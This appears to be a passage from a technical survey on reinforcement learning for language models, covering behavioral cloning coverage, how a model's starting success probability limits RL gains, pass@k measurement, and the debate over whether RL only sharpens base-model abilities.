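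Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that behavioral cloning from too few demonstrations can make later improvement impossible. For any ε up to 1/8, there are two environments and a demonstrator for which a policy cloned from fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations has at least a 50% chance of leaving out an essential action. When it does, every policy restricted to the cloned policy's actions is more than ε worse than the demonstrator, and no amount of practice with the cloned policy reveals which of the two environments the robot is in.

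Adding random actions everywhere restores coverage, but it spoils behaviour in states where the demonstrations were clear. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add randomness only where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. They start from a uniform prior over demonstrators and average over the posterior. In a state that the demonstrations visited T(s) times, with action a taken T(s, a) times, the averaged policy gives a the probability

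(T(s, a) + 1) / (T(s) + A).

The final policy follows this rule with a small weight of about 1/max(A, H) and the cloned policy otherwise.

Suppose there are 10 actions and 20 steps, so the weight is 5 percent. In a state that appears 4 times in the data, always with the same action, the averaged policy gives each of the other nine actions 7.1 percent, and the final policy gives each 0.36 percent. If the state appears 1,000 times, the final policy gives each of them only 0.005 percent. Over a 20-step episode through states like this one, the chance of ever departing from the demonstrator's action is about 0.9 percent, compared with 60 percent under 5 percent uniform noise.

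The mixture matches plain cloning's worst-case rate in reward, and it gives each rare demonstrator action at least about 1/(A + H) of the probability the demonstrator gives it, up to logarithmic factors. No policy with the same guarantee on reward can do much better than 1/A. The coverage guarantee applies only to single actions. If an episode passes through many poorly covered states, the factors multiply, as they do when a model covers individual tokens well but whole answers poorly.

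For continuous robot movements, Wagenmaker and colleagues train several predictors on resampled copies of the demonstrations and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. They then train the policy on the demonstrated actions with noise of that size added. On three simulated tasks from Robomimic, a robot manipulation benchmark, they used 1,000 practice episodes to train a value function, which picked the best of several sampled actions at each step. The success rate rose from 59.4 percent with plain cloning to 74.2 percent on Lift, from 70.3 to 75.0 on Can and from 44.8 to 52.4 on Square. Noise that ignored this uncertainty did better on Can, reaching 77.9 percent, but with 2,000 episodes the uncertainty-based noise was slightly ahead there too, at 84.5 percent against 82.4.

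## Whether language models behave as the bounds predict

The theorems about outcome rewards predict that if a model starts with probability p of giving a rewarded answer, learning should take on the order of 1/p attempts, and that feedback on partial progress should reduce that number. Researchers can check this on real models, but p is often too small to measure. Much of the dispute over what reinforcement learning can teach a language model depends on this problem.

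### Changing the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed p directly while keeping the task the same. They trained four open models to produce a 14-word film quotation, rewarding only the exact words, so C is one over the starting probability. To raise that probability, they fine-tuned copies of each model on a mixture of quotations, 20 percent of which were the target. The table gives success rates over 10,000 samples before and after reinforcement learning.

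| Model | Fine-tuned on the quotation | Success before | C | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 42.8% | 2.3 | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | yes | 28.8% | 3.5 | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | yes | 14.0% | 7 | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | yes | 8.0% | 13 | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | no | 3.5% | 28 | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | no | 0.48% | 208 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | no | 0.31% | 323 | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 0 | probably over 3,300 | 0 |

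The results follow C closely and depend little on model size. The largest model did best when it had seen the quotation and worst when it had not. Clay and colleagues also trained copies to avoid the quotation, and all of these stayed at zero throughout.

They describe a strict threshold between a starting probability of 3.5 percent, where Qwen2-7B learned after a plateau of 40 steps, and one of 0.5 percent, where Qwen3-1.7B failed. Sample complexity that rises steadily with C explains the results at least as well. A starting probability seven times lower should make the plateau about seven times longer, or roughly 290 steps, and Qwen3-1.7B had already improved twentyfold when training ended.

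The second task was a single problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 5 of 128 attempts before training and in 13 of 128 after training with a reward for the correct answer. A copy fine-tuned on a correct derivation improved from 27 to 86 percent. A starting probability of 3.9 percent led to little learning here, although 3.5 percent was enough for the quotation, so a threshold measured on one task does not necessarily carry over to another. One possible reason is that many derivations, including lucky guesses, end in the right number, and reinforcing one of them does little for the others.

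Partial credit changed the outcome for the unmodified model, which reached 92 percent when a second language model awarded points for five milestones in the reference solution. This agrees with the theory of process rewards, though here too the grading relied on a known route to the answer. A copy trained to avoid the correct answer earned increasing partial credit, up to an average reward of about 0.6, but never solved the problem.

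### Estimating very small probabilities

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu estimated the likelihood quantile of two language models on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. They drew 64 answers per problem from Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, and from Qwen3-8B, the same model after further training for reasoning. Qwen3-8B had the higher quantile except on the hardest problems, where both were at zero. They conclude that the further training did not extend the model beyond problems that the base model already covered.

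The measurement supports a weaker conclusion. A model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success probability of up to 4.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The sampling rule also allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so some answers to which the model gives a nonzero probability could never be sampled. Two models could also have the same curve but fail on different problems, because a quantile gives the share of very hard problems without identifying them.

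Researchers usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the expected pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success probability per attempt | Within 64 attempts | Within 256 attempts | Within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 23% | 64% |
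| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 0.006% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 256 attempts, the last three rows look nearly the same, but the theory's predictions for them differ greatly because C is 10,000 in the first, a million in the second and infinite in the third. A training run could make enough attempts to learn the first, a large run might make enough to learn the second, and no run could learn the third from outcome rewards alone. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row suggest that p is probably below 3/n, so a researcher needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success when p is 1 in 10,000.

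Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses uniformly at random has a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

For similar reasons, an AI system's solution to a long-open mathematical problem is weak evidence about coverage unless its developers report how they trained it and how it searched. One success in a million independent attempts suggests a success probability of about one in a million per attempt. A system that saves partial results and builds on them needs only a reasonable chance of making the next useful step, not of writing the whole proof at once. The number of problems the same system failed to solve also matters, as does the model's success rate before reinforcement learning.

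### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens

The best-known evidence that training stays within the base model's limits comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

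In a controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

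Researchers also call this pattern sharpening, because the model becomes more reliable only on problems it could already solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the starting model could solve 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Lucky guesses do not explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the AIME problems that each model rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid derivation in five of its six clear cases, and the trained model did in four of its six.

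They also claim that the base model already contains every reasoning path the trained model uses, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured how well the base model predicted each token of the trained model's answers on two problems. Small differences per token compound over a long answer. If each token divides the answer's probability by 1.06 on average instead of 1.05, a 1,000-token answer is about 13,000 times less likely. An answer can therefore look typical token by token and still belong to a group that the base model almost never produces.

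The size of the training run matters too. Each step used 128 problems and 8 answers to each, so 450 steps drew about 230 answers per problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of drawing a correct answer during training is about 2 percent, unless progress on other problems raises it. A passive learner with that many samples should behave as Yue and colleagues observed. They leave open whether a larger run would overtake the base model. Drawing 32 answers per problem at each step instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

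### Why training can lose rare solutions

A lack of correct samples explains why pass@256 does not rise, but not why it falls. Coverage collapse could explain the fall. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives another possible explanation. It models a chain of reasoning as a path through a tree of states, where some steps are common under the pretrained model and others are rare. Several paths are valid for each type of question, but only some of them solve any particular question. In the paper's example, comparing two decimals from left to right settles whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but deciding whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0 requires arithmetic.

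Theorem 3.1 of Bu and colleagues states that REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, with exact gradients and no KL penalty, eventually push the probability of every rare valid path below any chosen level. The model then fails on all questions that only rare paths can solve. This happens because a common path is correct on more questions than a rare one, so it has a larger advantage at every state the two share.

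In this setting, a policy maximises its reward by forgetting rare paths. It sees the type of question but not its details, so it does best on a single attempt by always taking the path that works most often. If the common path solves 90 percent of questions and the rare path the other 10 percent, a policy that always takes the common path succeeds 90 percent of the time, however many attempts it makes. A policy that takes the common path 90 percent of the time and the rare path 10 percent, as in the earlier example of two rules, does worse on one attempt (82 percent) but better within eight (95.7 percent). In coverage collapse, by contrast, the learner loses the answer with the highest reward.

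The model assumes that a path's chance of being correct is proportional to its probability under the base model, so rare paths are rarely useful by construction. Bu and colleagues prove that discarding easy questions and adding a KL penalty both help keep rare paths. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, however, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 gave about the same pass@1 as no penalty and a much lower pass@128. Another option is to change the objective. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the best policy for success within k attempts under a KL penalty, so the choice of k controls how far the policy concentrates.

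Sampling at a higher temperature does not recover the lost solutions. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, and it still trailed the base model at large k. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) reports that raising the temperature lowers Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate over several attempts, but not that of its instruction-tuned counterpart, which had less reinforcement learning.

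Single-attempt accuracy can rise even when the reward is uninformative. Clay and colleagues trained two models with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already tended to answer such questions correctly, improved. The supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 fell from 86 to about 32 percent on GSM8K. Repeated updates on the same few prompts made each model's likely answers even more likely, whether they were right or wrong.

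### Abilities that the starting model did not show

Other experiments found gains on tasks that the starting model seemed unable to do. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL, which trains for much longer than usual and made gains on puzzles about shapes built from letters. They also ran a more controlled test, for which they invented a programming language based on an old factory-building game, so that no solutions could have been in the training data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each.

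GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but fewer than one in 10,000 programs were fully correct by then. Sun and colleagues then switched back to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then climbed quickly. The final model solved all of the test problems within 128 attempts.

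This shows that reinforcement learning can take a model from no measurable success to mastery, but the model's initial chance of success may not have been zero. The 12,800 failed attempts put the average success rate below about 0.023 percent. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be a 28 percent chance of seeing no success in that many attempts. Training used 768 answers per step, so at that rate the 450-step plateau would have contained about 35 correct programs. The 742 training problems belonged to one family, so a success on one could teach a strategy for the rest. The hard cases in the lower bounds rule out this kind of transfer. The gains extended to harder versions of the same tasks and to combinations of practised skills, but not to problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

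*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports the clearest negative result. A model fine-tuned only on programs that use one skill solved none of 500 tasks that combine two, even with 512 attempts at each. These 256,000 failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 85,000. GRPO left pass@64 at 1 percent or less in all four configurations. When the fine-tuning data included 100 combined examples, pass@64 started at 20.4 percent and GRPO added 2.1 points, but that gain disappeared by 512 attempts.

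*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training by reinforcement learning alone generalised to problems with more numbers and to solution shapes that had not appeared in training. The two results need not conflict, because a shape that is new to training may still have a small probability under the starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found both effects in small models trained on move-by-move puzzles. On harder puzzles, reinforcement learning more often produced correct moves that had been absent, but it also more often strengthened wrong ones.

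Training on a few solutions from a stronger model can supply the missing coverage. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. They then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, ran GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary GRPO. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

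### Early checkpoints and targeted data

If coverage is what matters, reinforcement learning should work as soon as pretraining has made success reasonably likely. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applying GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. Starting from the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent. From checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds did not improve at all, and the reported figures exclude those runs. This variation is expected when successes are rare, because whether a run finds enough of them early on depends on chance.

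Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH problems, and Bansal and colleagues compared two remedies. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its starting accuracy but not the gain from training. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the small model's pretraining substantially increased the gain. Across checkpoints, a higher pass@k before training generally meant a higher pass@k afterwards, so a developer can estimate with little compute whether reinforcement learning is worth running.

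They also dispute that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's output distribution. In their experiments, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint. When applied after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, so they conclude that the fine-tuning causes the sharpening. But Yue and colleagues also trained directly from pretrained models on mathematics and still saw pass@256 fall.

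The choice of k, the number of attempts per problem, may account for much of the disagreement. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 28 percent chance of solving it within 32 attempts. If training raises the rate to 10 percent, that chance rises to 97 percent. Within 256 attempts, the same improvement raises the chance only from 92 to almost 100 percent. A gain that looks like expansion at 32 attempts can therefore look like sharpening at 256. Bansal and colleagues also started from much weaker models, which had more room to improve.

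### A test of active exploration

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* tests whether RepExp, which favours answers with novel features, reduces the feedback needed. In experiments with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp chose which answers from a large pool to check. It improved on random choice by more than 50 percent in the number of checks needed to find a correct answer, on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming benchmark and an arithmetic puzzle. As in the theory, RepExp saves only reward queries, because the model must still generate the whole pool. It also cannot help if the pool contains no correct answer.

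A second experiment uses RepExp's bonus during GRPO training. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the same model trained without it solved in 256. Across the experiment's three mathematics benchmarks, the bonus reduced the number of attempts needed by a factor of 3.2 to 13.4. It also prevented the usual decline at large k, where ordinary GRPO did worse than the starting model. These gains are much larger than those reported for XPO. However, the bonus compares an answer only with others from the same group, all drawn from the current policy, so it can stop training from discarding rare solutions but cannot direct the model to solutions it has almost no chance of drawing.
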